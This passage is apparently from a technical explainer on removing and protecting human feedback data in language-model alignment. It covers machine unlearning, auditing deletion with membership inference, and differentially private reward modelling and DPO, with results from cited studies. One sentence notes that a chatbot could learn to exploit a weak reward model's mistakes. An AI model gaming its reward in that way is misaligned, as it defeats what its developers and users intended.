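Even 2% is a lot for one thumbs-down. Companies normally release new models every few months, so they can leave the deleted data out of the next one, as Anthropic promises for deleted chats. The old feedback could still affect the next model indirectly if that model learns from answers that the old model wrote or scored.

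SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, makes retraining cheaper by limiting where each record can have an effect. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced it in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). For a reward model with 100,000 preference pairs, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the pairs into 20 shards of 5,000 and train a separate reward model on each.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save a copy of the model, then add the second slice, save another copy, and so on.
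3. To score an answer, average the scores of the 20 models.
4. When someone asks for deletion, find the shard and slice that contain their pair. Go back to the copy saved before that slice and train again from there without the pair.

The developer retrains on at most 5,000 pairs instead of 100,000. In the researchers' tests, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times as fast on a dataset of photographed house numbers, and only 1.36 times as fast on a harder image task.

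Sharding saves less retraining when many deletion requests arrive together. Fifty requests that fall randomly among 20 shards will affect 18 or 19 of them on average. Sharding also saves less when one person's ratings are spread over many shards, so a developer should put all of a rater's data in the same shard. This requires rater IDs, which companies remove to protect people's privacy.

SISA suits reward models, whose scores are easy to average. It is much less practical for the finished chatbot, because a company would have to run 20 large language models to write each answer.

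### Changing a model without retraining

Approximate unlearning tries to estimate the result of retraining and adjust the existing model to match it. This works very well in the simplest case. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of ln(73/27), or 0.995 points. If someone who chose B asks for deletion, the lead should become ln(73/26), or 1.032.

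The developer can estimate the new lead without fitting the model again. The first step is to find how strongly the deleted choice influenced the score. For a choice of B, this equals the predicted probability of A, here 0.73. The developer then divides it by 99 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 19.5, which measures how much the other 99 choices limit any change in the score. Adding the result, 0.037, to the old lead gives 1.032, which matches the lead from retraining to three decimal places.

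Training the model on the opposite of a person's choice would replace that person's opinion instead of removing it.

| What the developer does with one choice of B | Choices of A and B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 73 and 27 | 0.995 |
| Removes it and fits the model again | 73 and 26 | 1.032 |
| Estimates the effect of removing it | 73 and 26 | 1.032 |
| Replaces it with a choice of A | 74 and 26 | 1.046 |

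Guo, Goldstein and colleagues extended this kind of estimate to models with many parameters in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020). They added random noise during training to hide the small error that remains, and proved a limit on how much the result could differ from a retrained model. Their proof covers simple models such as logistic regression. It could apply to a reward model if the developer leaves the underlying language model unchanged and trains only a final layer on the pairs. It does not cover a language model whose weights have all changed.

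For large models, engineers usually rely on rougher methods, such as gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make an example more likely, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the data to be forgotten less likely. The developer also continues ordinary training on other data to prevent damage to the model. If gradient ascent goes too far, the model starts to produce nonsense. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to reduce this problem. It treats the unwanted text as a rejected response with no preferred response, and its updates get weaker as the text becomes less likely.

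The best-known tests of these methods have involved removing text rather than ratings. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues used eight methods to try to make seven-billion-parameter models forget Harry Potter books or news articles. Most of the methods at least partly stopped the models from reproducing the text, but only one avoided serious leaks about whether the text had been in the training data.

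Information removed from a model can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined methods for removing information while keeping the model useful. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. This rose to 83% after the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The methods had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

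These results apply to preference data only by analogy. A book contains many facts that researchers can test a model on, whereas a rating usually makes one answer slightly more likely than another. That effect may be easier to remove, but its removal is also harder to verify.

### How a regulator could check

The natural way to test whether deletion worked is to run a membership inference attack on the deleted pairs. If it did, the attack should not distinguish them from similar pairs that the developer never used, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also a bad sign, because it suggests that the developer has lowered the model's scores for the deleted answers so far that they stand out.

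This test is weak for a single rater. Suppose a rater deletes 67 pairs, the median number in Community Alignment, and the regulator compares them with 10,000 others. By chance alone, the AUROC would fall between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of such tests, if the pairs are independent. Feng and colleagues' PPO models might have passed even if no data had been deleted, but for their DPO models trained on Stack Exchange, the test would easily have shown whether deletion had worked.

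The EDPB cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. A regulator should therefore use several attacks, and repeat them after storing the weights less precisely or training the model a little more. It could also submit invented feedback before training, request its deletion later, and check the model for traces of it.

Inspecting a finished model cannot establish, even in principle, whether a person's feedback has been removed from it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a given record can produce practically the same model. They concluded that an auditor has to check the process that produced the model. A regulator could ask for a list of every dataset and model made from a feedback record, and for logs that show which data each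 training run used. A reward model is often small enough to retrain for comparison, much as Verhoeven and colleagues did with different selections of users.

### Does differential privacy make deletion unnecessary?

User-level differential privacy limits how much one person's combined contributions can change the trained model. A model trained this way would probably have been almost the same without that person's contributions, so retraining it after a deletion request might seem pointless.

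Mathematically, this is a good argument when the privacy budget is small. At ε = 0.1, ignoring δ, one person's data can make any result more or less likely by a factor of at most about 1.1. An attacker who started with even odds that the person had contributed could guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues' definition of removal sets the same kind of limit on the difference between an updated model and a retrained one, so a model trained with DP meets it before the developer does anything to remove the data.

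The guarantee weakens as more people ask for deletion. If k people leave, the budget for the group is kε. With 100 people and ε = 0.1, the group's budget is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000, almost no limit. Each of the 100 still has the original protection, but the guarantee no longer ensures that the model would be almost the same if everyone in the group were removed. With a larger ε, the guarantee is weak even for one person, since the factor is nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

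The neurologist in the engineer's message also has a right to erasure, but user-level DP may not protect information about them. It hides only what each patient contributed, so the model could still learn a fact about the neurologist if many patients mentioned it.

Under EU law, differential privacy (DP) probably cannot count as a way to erase data, because Article 17 requires erasure and has no exception for data with little influence on the model. But DP might make erasure from the model unnecessary by making the model anonymous. The EDPB lists DP among the techniques that regulators should consider when they assess whether a model is anonymous, but it sets no value for ε and does not treat any single technique as conclusive. A developer would still need to test the model against attacks and show that extraction was very unlikely for every person in the data.

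If the developer keeps the stored record or a copy after a valid deletion request and trains another model on it, the developer is using the person's data again, however private the first training run was. Privacy loss also adds up across models, so ten models trained with ε = 1 each can have a combined ε of up to 10 for someone whose data the developer used in all of them.

People may also want deletion for reasons other than secrecy. A contractor might object to helping a particular company, and a user might have learned that the company broke a promise. Telling them their contribution made almost no difference does not address these complaints. The FTC's settlements suggest that an American regulator might not accept that answer either.

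Differential privacy is more useful as protection until the model is retrained. A developer could delete the stored record and its copies immediately, and leave the person's data out of the next scheduled model. Until then, a small privacy budget would limit what the old model could reveal. This would fit CNIL's acceptance of periodic retraining, and the developer wouldn't have to rely on approximate unlearning that nobody can properly check.

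## How can a single rating be kept private in training, and what does that cost?

A developer who wants to train with differential privacy (DP) must first decide what to hide. Label DP hides which response the rater preferred and treats the prompt and both responses as public. Record-level DP hides the whole entry, including the prompt and responses. This choice largely determines how much accuracy the model loses, because a preference between two responses is a single bit of information, while the conversation it refers to can run to several pages.

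Label DP suits paid comparisons of public text, but it doesn't protect a user's own prompt. A chatbot could repeat the engineer's message about Parkinson's disease word for word and still satisfy label DP, as long as it didn't reveal which answer the engineer preferred. HH-RLHF is harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues treat its prompts as public, while Cho and Sun point out that they can resemble real questions about health, law or money.

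Label DP limits what an attacker can learn about a rater's choice. Seeing the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, however much computing power the attacker has. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 60% chance that a rater preferred A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At ε = 1, seeing the model can raise these odds to at most 4.1 to 1, or 80%.

### Flipping labels at random

The simplest way to achieve label DP is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to help people answer awkward survey questions honestly. A computer keeps each label with probability p and otherwise swaps it for the opposite one, where

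p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The computer is then e^ε times as likely to keep the true label as to swap it, which satisfies the definition of DP with δ = 0. At ε = 1, it keeps the label 73% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers and 730 prefer A. After randomised response at ε = 1, about 534 of those 730 labels still favour A, and about 73 of the other 270 now do too. The developer sees roughly 606 votes for A, or 61%. If q is the true share and r the share after flipping, then on average

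r = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q

The developer knows p, so it can solve for q by subtracting 0.27 from 0.61 and dividing by 0.46, which gives 73% again.

Dividing by 0.46 also makes the random error in r 2.16 times as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the developer needs 2.16², or about 4.7, times as many ratings to get back the original precision. This figure applies when people are evenly split, because flipping then leaves the labels evenly split. If 90% of people prefer A, the developer needs about 11 times as many ratings, because flipping makes the vote much closer, which increases the random error.

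| Privacy budget | Chance of keeping a label | Ratings needed for an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 times as many |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many |
| ε = 2 | 88% | 1.7 times as many |
| ε = 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many |

At ε = 1, the 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF would be about as informative as 34,000 unflipped ones, or fewer if many of the questions had an obvious answer.

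Randomised response can protect the collected labels as well as the finished model. If a rater's browser randomly flips some labels before sending them, the developer has no record of the rater's true choices, so a leak or a court order can't expose them. Differential privacy researchers call this the local model. In the central model, the developer holds the true labels and adds randomness later.

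### Correcting the loss

An ordinary reward model treats flipped labels as real preferences. In the example above, it would fit a 61% preference for A instead of 73%, and the gap between the two scores would shrink from about 1 point to 0.43. With enough data, the model would still score A higher, but it would underestimate how strongly people prefer it.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, considered two ways to correct for the flipped labels. The obvious one is to work out how likely each label is after flipping, and fit the scores to those probabilities. They could bound this method's error only when ε was above a threshold that depends on how large the rewards can be. At smaller values of ε, which give stronger privacy, the function that training minimises may no longer curve steeply enough towards one best answer.

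Their alternative changes the penalty for each label. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary penalty when a rater chooses A, and ℓ(B) the penalty when the rater chooses B. When the developer receives the label A, the corrected penalty is

p × ℓ(A) − (1 − p) × ℓ(B)

and for the label B, the two swap places. If A leads by one point, the ordinary penalties are 0.31 and 1.31. At ε = 1, the corrected penalties are −0.12 for a received A and 0.88 for a received B. A rater who truly chose A produces the first 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, for an average of 0.145. This is exactly 0.46 times the ordinary penalty of 0.31. The same holds for a rater who chose B, so the errors cancel on average and the corrected penalty has its minimum in the right place.

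Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error of this method grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is again 2.16 at ε = 1. They also proved that no method in the local model can do much better, provided the rewards are not too large. The factor is larger when raters choose among more options. With four answers, as in the Community Alignment dataset, the computer keeps the rater's favourite only 48% of the time at ε = 1, and the factor is 3.3.

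In the central model, the developer can add noise once to the whole calculation instead of to every label. With 100 times as many comparisons, the extra error then shrinks about 100-fold, compared with tenfold in the local model. A large company would therefore lose much less accuracy to privacy protection if its raters trusted it with their true choices. The proofs assume a reward model that only weights a fixed list of features, and the researchers tested them on simulated data with up to 10,000 comparisons and ten features. This setup is much simpler than a language model, although the last layer of a reward model works in much the same way.

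### Adding noise to protect the whole record

Record-level DP needs a method that hides the text as well. The standard one is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, a long list of numbers showing how each of the model's weights should change. It averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. DP-SGD changes this in two ways:

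1. It limits the length of each example's gradient to a maximum, C. It would divide a gradient of length 5C by five, and leave a gradient of length C/2 alone.
2. It adds random noise, with a spread proportional to C, to every number in the average.

The update is then

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (average of the limited gradients + noise)

The limit keeps any single record from moving the model by more than a known amount, and the noise is large enough to hide a move of that size. Every update uses some of the privacy budget, so the developer also needs software to track the total.

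In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wu, Inan and others applied this kind of protection throughout RLHF. Having several stages makes this harder. If the reward model and the main model both train on the same ratings with ε = 1, the simplest accounting gives a total of ε = 2. The developer can keep the total at 1 by training each stage on a different half of the ratings, but then each has less to learn from. The researchers also had to change the reinforcement learning algorithm, because the usual one keeps generating new answers during training, which makes the privacy loss hard to track. According to Jiang and colleagues, earlier DP alignment methods typically used models no bigger than RoBERTa or GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

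DP-SGD has had mixed results on larger models. Jiang and colleagues used it to train the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF with DPO. Even with a weak guarantee of ε = 16, the model favoured the response that people preferred in only 55% of test pairs, compared with about 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD handles each example's gradient separately. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to the noise, which DP-SGD adds to billions of weights even though the useful signal lies in relatively few directions.

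Gao and Yang had much more success. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with the ones people had preferred. DP-SGD with DPO raised its win rate from 21% to 60% at ε = 0.5, close to the 65% they got without privacy. The dataset and the learning rate may both help explain the contrast. Jiang and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their experiments, while Gao and Yang searched for one that suited DP-SGD and chose a rate 20 times as high. DP-SGD shortens the gradients, so a rate that suits ordinary training can leave the model almost unchanged. The 55% therefore probably makes record-level DP look more damaging to performance than it is.

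### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun apply differential privacy only to the reward model and use its scores to choose answers, without going back to the ratings. They therefore don't have to divide the data or the privacy budget between stages.

The later steps inherit the guarantee through a property called post-processing. Suppose the ratings affect a chatbot's behaviour only through the reward model. A particular behaviour then occurs only if training produces one of the reward models that lead to it. DP already limits how much one record can change the probability of getting one of those models, so it also limits how much that record can change the probability of the behaviour. This holds for any later step, including ordinary reinforcement learning, however many times the developer repeats it.

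The privacy protection holds only if later steps don't use the protected records again, and this condition is easy to break by accident. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used customers' prompts for both the comparisons and the reinforcement learning stage. A private reward model would not have protected the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so a developer following Cho and Sun would need public or invented prompts for that stage.

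A reward model is also easier to train privately than a chatbot. Cho and Sun leave the underlying language model unchanged and train only a final layer that converts its features into a score. The gradient for a pair is the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so its length is limited. DP-SGD therefore rarely needs to shorten a gradient, which distorts training. A chatbot's gradient has no such limit and can become very large when the model assigns a response a very low probability.

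In theory, the error that privacy adds shrinks quickly as the data grows. The gap between the resulting model and the ideal one has a part that exists even without privacy, proportional to d/n, and a part due to privacy, proportional to d/(n²ε²), where n is the number of pairs and d the number of features. Doubling the data halves the first part and cuts the second to a quarter. With randomised response, by contrast, the developer needs 4.7 times as many ratings at ε = 1 as it would without privacy, however large the dataset.

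Cho and Sun tested the method with Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the preferred response in a test pair.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| DPO with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private main model, half the data each | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

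The results are encouraging, but the comparison is uneven. For the first method, the score comes from the reward model, which is used only to rank responses. For the others, it is the probability that the chatbot gives to the whole response, which also depends on things like length. The table has no result without privacy, so we can't tell from it how much DP reduced accuracy. Accuracy hardly changes between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, which suggests that noise is no longer the main problem. Cho and Sun think the unchanged language model limits accuracy.

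To answer a user, the system has the original chatbot write several candidates and picks the one the reward model scores highest. In one test, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The system chose an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more. The reward model can pick a good answer only if the chatbot has written one, and each extra candidate takes more computing time.

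### Hiding only the label in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to protect. Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, instead uses the simple effect that changing a label has on DPO training.

Take a prompt with two responses, and let v be the change in the model's weights that most directly makes the first response more likely relative to the second. Let ψ be the model's current probability that the rater prefers the second response. If the label favours the first response, training moves the weights in the direction of v by an amount proportional to ψ. If it favours the second, training moves them in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to 1 − ψ. An attacker who knows the text already knows v, so the label affects only how far and which way the weights move along one line, and the billions of other directions need no added noise.

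PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

Suppose the model is undecided, so ψ = 0.5. At ε = 1, a label for the first response moves the weights by 1.08 towards it 73% of the time, and by 1.08 away from it 27% of the time. The average is 0.5 towards it, the same as in ordinary DPO. A label for the second response leads to the same two moves with the probabilities reversed, so a single move is weak evidence of the label. Many of the errors cancel when the moves are averaged over a batch of 64 examples. In practice, the computer multiplies each example's loss by a random number, which adds almost no training time.

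These updates are exactly the ones a developer would get by flipping the labels with randomised response and then training DPO with Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, divided by 2p − 1. PrivDPO could therefore also work in the local model, with each label flipped on the rater's own device. Flipping each label once and keeping the result would also reduce the privacy loss when the developer goes through the data several times. PrivDPO draws new random numbers on each pass, so three passes at ε = 1 add up to ε = 3, while labels flipped once can be reused with no further privacy loss.

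Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with uncorrected randomised response, so their results mainly show how much the correction helps. The table gives reward accuracy, the share of HH-RLHF test pairs in which training favoured the response that people preferred.

| Model | No privacy | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Randomised response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomised response, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
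| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers who made this dataset only about 63% of the time, so low accuracy is expected even without privacy. Guessing gives 50%, and of the accuracy the Qwen model gained above that level without privacy, it kept about 92% at ε = 1 and 64% at ε = 0.5. Most of the results come from a single run, and accuracy varied by about a percentage point between runs in early tests, so the 1.2-point loss at ε = 1 could be partly chance. The 5.4-point loss at ε = 0.5 is too large for chance to explain. DP-SGD reached only 55% at ε = 16, but that figure isn't directly comparable because DP-SGD also protects the text.

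Reward accuracy also imperfectly predicts the quality of a chatbot's answers. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the Qwen models, it preferred the PrivDPO answer (at ε = 0.5) to the ordinary DPO answer 48.7% of the time, almost a tie despite PrivDPO's lower reward accuracy. The figure was 42.7% for the Llama model and 40.2% for Pythia.

A private version of DPO does not protect the labels if an earlier training stage reveals them. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset. This makes those responses more likely, which reveals the choices that PrivDPO is supposed to hide. Jiang and colleagues fine-tune equally on both the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping a label then has no effect on this stage, so it uses none of the privacy budget. But the model is also trained to write the rejected responses, some of which people rejected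 because they were harmful. The non-private results in the table come from models that imitated only preferred responses, so the gap between the private and non-private results already includes the effect of this change.

PROPS, a label DP method from 2025, trains in several stages and uses the model from one stage to help label data for the next. Jiang and colleagues object that the extra stages make PROPS hard to use with large models, and that it fine-tunes on part of the data without privacy protection, which is the same kind of leak.

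### Training on synthetic preferences

DPPrefSyn, the method from Gao and Yang that resisted membership inference, protects the whole record and produces synthetic preference pairs for training. It works as follows:

1. A public model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts the list for the rejected response from the list for the preferred one. It then uses private versions of two standard statistical techniques to shorten the results to 20 numbers and sort them into five clusters of similar preferences.
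2. It trains a simple reward model on each cluster with DP-SGD.
3. A language model writes five answers to each public prompt, with at least 52,000 prompts in the main tests. For each prompt, the method picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses that cluster's reward model to choose the best and worst answers. These become a new preference pair.

The three steps that use the original data share one privacy budget. At a total of ε = 4, shortening the lists and sorting them each use 0.5, and the reward models get the rest. The developer can then train any number of models on the synthetic pairs, with DPO or any other method, because further processing of a private output doesn't weaken its guarantee. With DP-SGD, every new model would use more of the budget. But the method discards any cluster with less than a ninth of the data, which could remove uncommon preferences.

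The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answers of a Pythia-2.8B model to the answers that people had preferred in the original data.

| Dataset | Before training | DP-SGD on real data, ε = 2 | Real data, no privacy | Synthetic data, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 12.1% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 56.5% |
| Reddit summaries | 11.6% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

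Private synthetic data beat real data without privacy mainly because Llama-7B-chat, which wrote the synthetic answers, writes better than many of the sources in the original datasets. On HH-RLHF, training a model only to imitate the chosen synthetic answers gave a win rate of 55% at ε = 2, and DPO added little more than a percentage point.

Gao and Yang tested how much of DPPrefSyn's lead over DP-SGD came from better answers. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, training DP-SGD on answers from the same Llama model that DPPrefSyn used raised its win rate from 6.1% to 9.5%. DPPrefSyn reached 11.9%, so better answers account for about three-fifths of its lead. Changing the model that generates the answers can reverse which method does better. A Llama-3-8B model trained on answers from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct had a win rate of 60%, compared with 46% for DP-SGD on real data, but its win rate was 42% when the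 answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

DPPrefSyn is therefore a good way to train a useful chatbot without exposing anyone's conversation. Its win rates are weaker evidence of how well it preserves what the original raters wanted, because a developer with access to a stronger model could get much of the benefit without any human ratings. The public prompts also have to resemble what users ask about. If none of them mentions a serious illness, the final model won't learn how people like the engineer want to discuss one.

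### Survey answers and very large budgets

In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) applied DP to answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, politics and the roles of men and women. For each of 94 questions, they combined the respondents' answers into one, usually the median, and trained language models of eight and nine billion parameters to predict it. Rewording each question 20 times gave them 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples.

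Randomised response did best. On Qwen3.5-9B, its smallest average error was 8.9% of the length of the answer scale, slightly better than the 9.2% without privacy. The smallest average error with DP-SGD was 14.5%, even with a privacy budget of more than 500.

However, randomised response achieved its best result at ε = 16, where it does practically nothing. For a question with four possible answers, the chance of changing a label is 3/(e^ε + 3). At ε = 9 this is less than one in 2,000, so randomised response would change fewer than one of the 1,500 labels on average. At ε = 16, it would almost certainly change none. The "private" and ordinary models then trained on the same labels, so the small difference between them must come from something else, such as chance variation in training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that large budgets offer only limited practical protection.

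A second experiment gives a better idea of how much privacy reduces the benefit of training. The researchers trained a model to match the spread of opinion in different countries, and measured the similarity between its answers and people's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity was 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy. Randomised response gave 0.84 at ε = 5 but only 0.75 at ε = 1, so the stronger privacy guarantee removed more than half of the improvement.

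In the main experiment, the label that randomised response hides is a group's combined answer, which is usually less sensitive than one person's. Each answer appears with about 20 different wordings, and the method treats every copy as a separate record, so someone who saw all 20 labels could often recover the answer by taking the most common one. Fully protecting the answer would require counting all the copies together, which makes the privacy budget 20 times as large.

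The study also tried the exponential mechanism, which directly protects each respondent's answer to a question. It picks a group's answer at random but strongly favours popular ones. At ε = 1, an answer chosen by ten more people than another is 148 times as likely to be picked. The mechanism's smallest error was 12.9%, but not all of that is due to privacy, because the mechanism favours the most common answer while the researchers measured error against the median.

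### How close this is to practice

When only the labels are kept private, the evidence suggests that ε = 1 is practical, at least for a developer with tens of thousands of comparisons and a corrected loss function. Jiang and colleagues also trained models of up to 32 billion parameters at ε = 0.5. Reward accuracy rose from 59.4% with three billion parameters to 65.6% with 14 billion, and was 65.2% with 32 billion. They did not report how accurate the larger models would have been without privacy, so it isn't clear whether larger models lose less accuracy to privacy or are just more accurate in general.

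It is less certain how much protecting whole records reduces performance. Cho and Sun used a model with two billion parameters, and Gao and Yang used models with up to eight billion. The companies with the most sensitive feedback train much more capable models, often with long reinforcement learning runs that were not part of these experiments. A private reward model should still protect the feedback there, because the post-processing guarantee holds for a model of any size. But a reward model that is right 59% of the time might not be accurate enough for long training, since the main model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

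Nearly all the results are averages over a test set, which can hide a large loss for a small group of raters. Other AI models judged the written answers. The privacy budgets also do not cover everything one person contributed.

The experiments also used public datasets or simulations instead of a company's live feedback. Jiang did the PrivDPO work during an internship at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but the paper reports no test on feedback from Alibaba's users. If a company said it trained on ratings with differential privacy, its users would need to know the value of ε, whether the protection covered their prompts or only their choices, and how many times the company had used the same data.

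## What does it cost to protect everything one person contributed?

Jiang and colleagues' PrivDPO protects one choice at a time, and Gao and Yang's DPPrefSyn protects one record at a time. If a rater makes 100 comparisons, each is protected separately and the privacy losses add up. At ε = 1 per comparison, the total is ε = 100, which gives the rater no practical protection.

A pattern of choices can also reveal what a single protected label hides. Suppose a rater prefers the religious answer to the secular one 20 times out of 20. At ε = 1, randomised response keeps each label with a probability of 73%, so about 15 of the 20 labels will still favour the religious answer, compared with about 5 for a rater who always prefers the secular one. If an attacker initially thinks the two kinds of rater are equally likely, then sees 15 religious and 5 secular choices under one worker number, the odds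 become about 22,000 to 1 that this rater prefers religious answers. An attacker who sees only the trained model would learn less, but the guarantee for single labels does not ensure this.

User-level differential privacy (DP) closes this gap. Its definition is the same as before, except that the two datasets now differ in everything one person contributed. The simplest way to achieve it is to divide one budget among all of a person's labels. With 100 labels and a total of ε = 1, each label gets 0.01, and randomised response keeps it with this probability:

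e^0.01 / (1 + e^0.01) = 50.25%

That is almost a coin toss. For the most prolific HH-RLHF workers, with about 6,500 comparisons each, the figure would be 50.004%.

Suppose 1,000 raters make 100 comparisons each, and the developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter answer. The table shows the typical error when each person's total ε is 1, assuming the raters are alike and evenly split.

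| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.16 percentage points |
| Flip all 100 labels per person, ε = 0.01 each | 32 percentage points |
| Keep one label per person and flip it at ε = 1 | 3.4 percentage points |
| Average each person's 100 choices, then add noise to the overall average | 0.2 percentage points |

With randomised response, the developer would get better results by throwing away 99% of the data. Averaging works much better because one person can change the overall average by at most a thousandth, however many comparisons they make. But averaging requires the developer to hold everyone's true choices, whereas with randomised response a rater's own device could flip the choices before sending them.

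### More ratings, larger errors

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, worked out how this affects a reward model that multiplies a fixed list of features by learned weights. Their formulas use four symbols:

- n is the number of raters.
- m is the number of ratings from each rater.
- d is the number of features.
- ε is the privacy budget for all of one person's choices.

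The error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, which the theory assumes are the same for every rater. With randomised response, the bound on the error is proportional to

d√m / (√n × ε)

Splitting the budget among m labels makes the random error about 2m/ε times as large, while having m times as many ratings reduces it only by a factor of √m, so the error grows with √m. If each person gives 100 ratings instead of 25, the error doubles even though the developer has four times as much data.

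Zhang and colleagues also proved that in the worst case, no user-level method can have an error much smaller than

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m × n × ε)

The first part comes from having a limited number of ratings and would exist even without privacy protection, which adds the second part. Both shrink as m grows, so in principle more data per person should help, as *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) had already found for other learning problems.

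AUP-RLHF, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, has an error of at most about

d/√(nm) + d√d/(√m × n × ε)

This also falls as people give more ratings. Its privacy part is d times as large as in the lower bound, so a better method may exist. Ignoring constants, AUP-RLHF should beat randomised response when m√n is larger than √d. With 50 ratings (m) from each of 1,800 people (n), that is true for any reward model with fewer than about 4.5 million features (d).

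### How AUP-RLHF works

AUP-RLHF trains the reward model in small steps, like DP-SGD, but it handles people instead of single ratings. Each step works as follows:

1. The computer picks a random batch of raters. For each rater, it calculates how each of their ratings would change the model's weights, and averages these changes.
2. It checks whether the raters' averages are close together. On average, a rater should be within a chosen distance, τ, of at least four-fifths of the batch. The check itself includes some random noise. If the batch fails, training stops.
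3. It removes outliers by counting how many raters are within 2τ of each person. In a batch of 60, it drops anyone with fewer than 30 and keeps anyone with at least 40. In between, the chance of staying rises steadily, so a rater with 35 has a 50% chance.
4. It averages the remaining raters' changes, adds noise proportional to τ, and updates the weights.

The noise has to hide the largest difference that one person could make. Ordinary user-level training adds enough noise to hide a person whose ratings pull the model as far as the rules permit, even if no such person is in the pool. AUP-RLHF first makes sure that the averages of each person's ratings in the batch are close together, so it can add less noise. If everyone's ratings follow the same underlying preferences, these averages move closer together as people give more ratings. With 100 ratings per person, the averages are spread a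 tenth as widely as single ratings.

Like PrivDPO, AUP-RLHF protects only people's choices and treats the prompts and responses as public.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues compared AUP-RLHF with randomised response and two methods studied in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Group privacy keeps at most k records per person, then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide k records at once. User-wise DP-SGD picks a batch of people, averages each person's gradients, scales down any average above a set size, and adds enough noise to hide one person.

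The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with privacy budgets of 3 and 8. In one task, the models continued film reviews in a positive tone, after training on 10 labels from each of 2,500 users. In the other, they summarised Reddit posts, after training on 50 labels from each of 1,800 users. AUP-RLHF beat the other three private methods in every combination of task, model and budget.

Private training on the feedback did not always improve the summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with those from the same model before reinforcement learning. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, and AUP-RLHF won 39% on Gemma, so the developer would have got better summaries by ignoring the feedback. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF won 63%, but a privacy budget that large guarantees little privacy.

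The noise levels for the summarisation data show how AUP-RLHF's advantage over user-wise DP-SGD depends on the budget.

| Ratings per person | ε | Noise with AUP-RLHF | Noise with user-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

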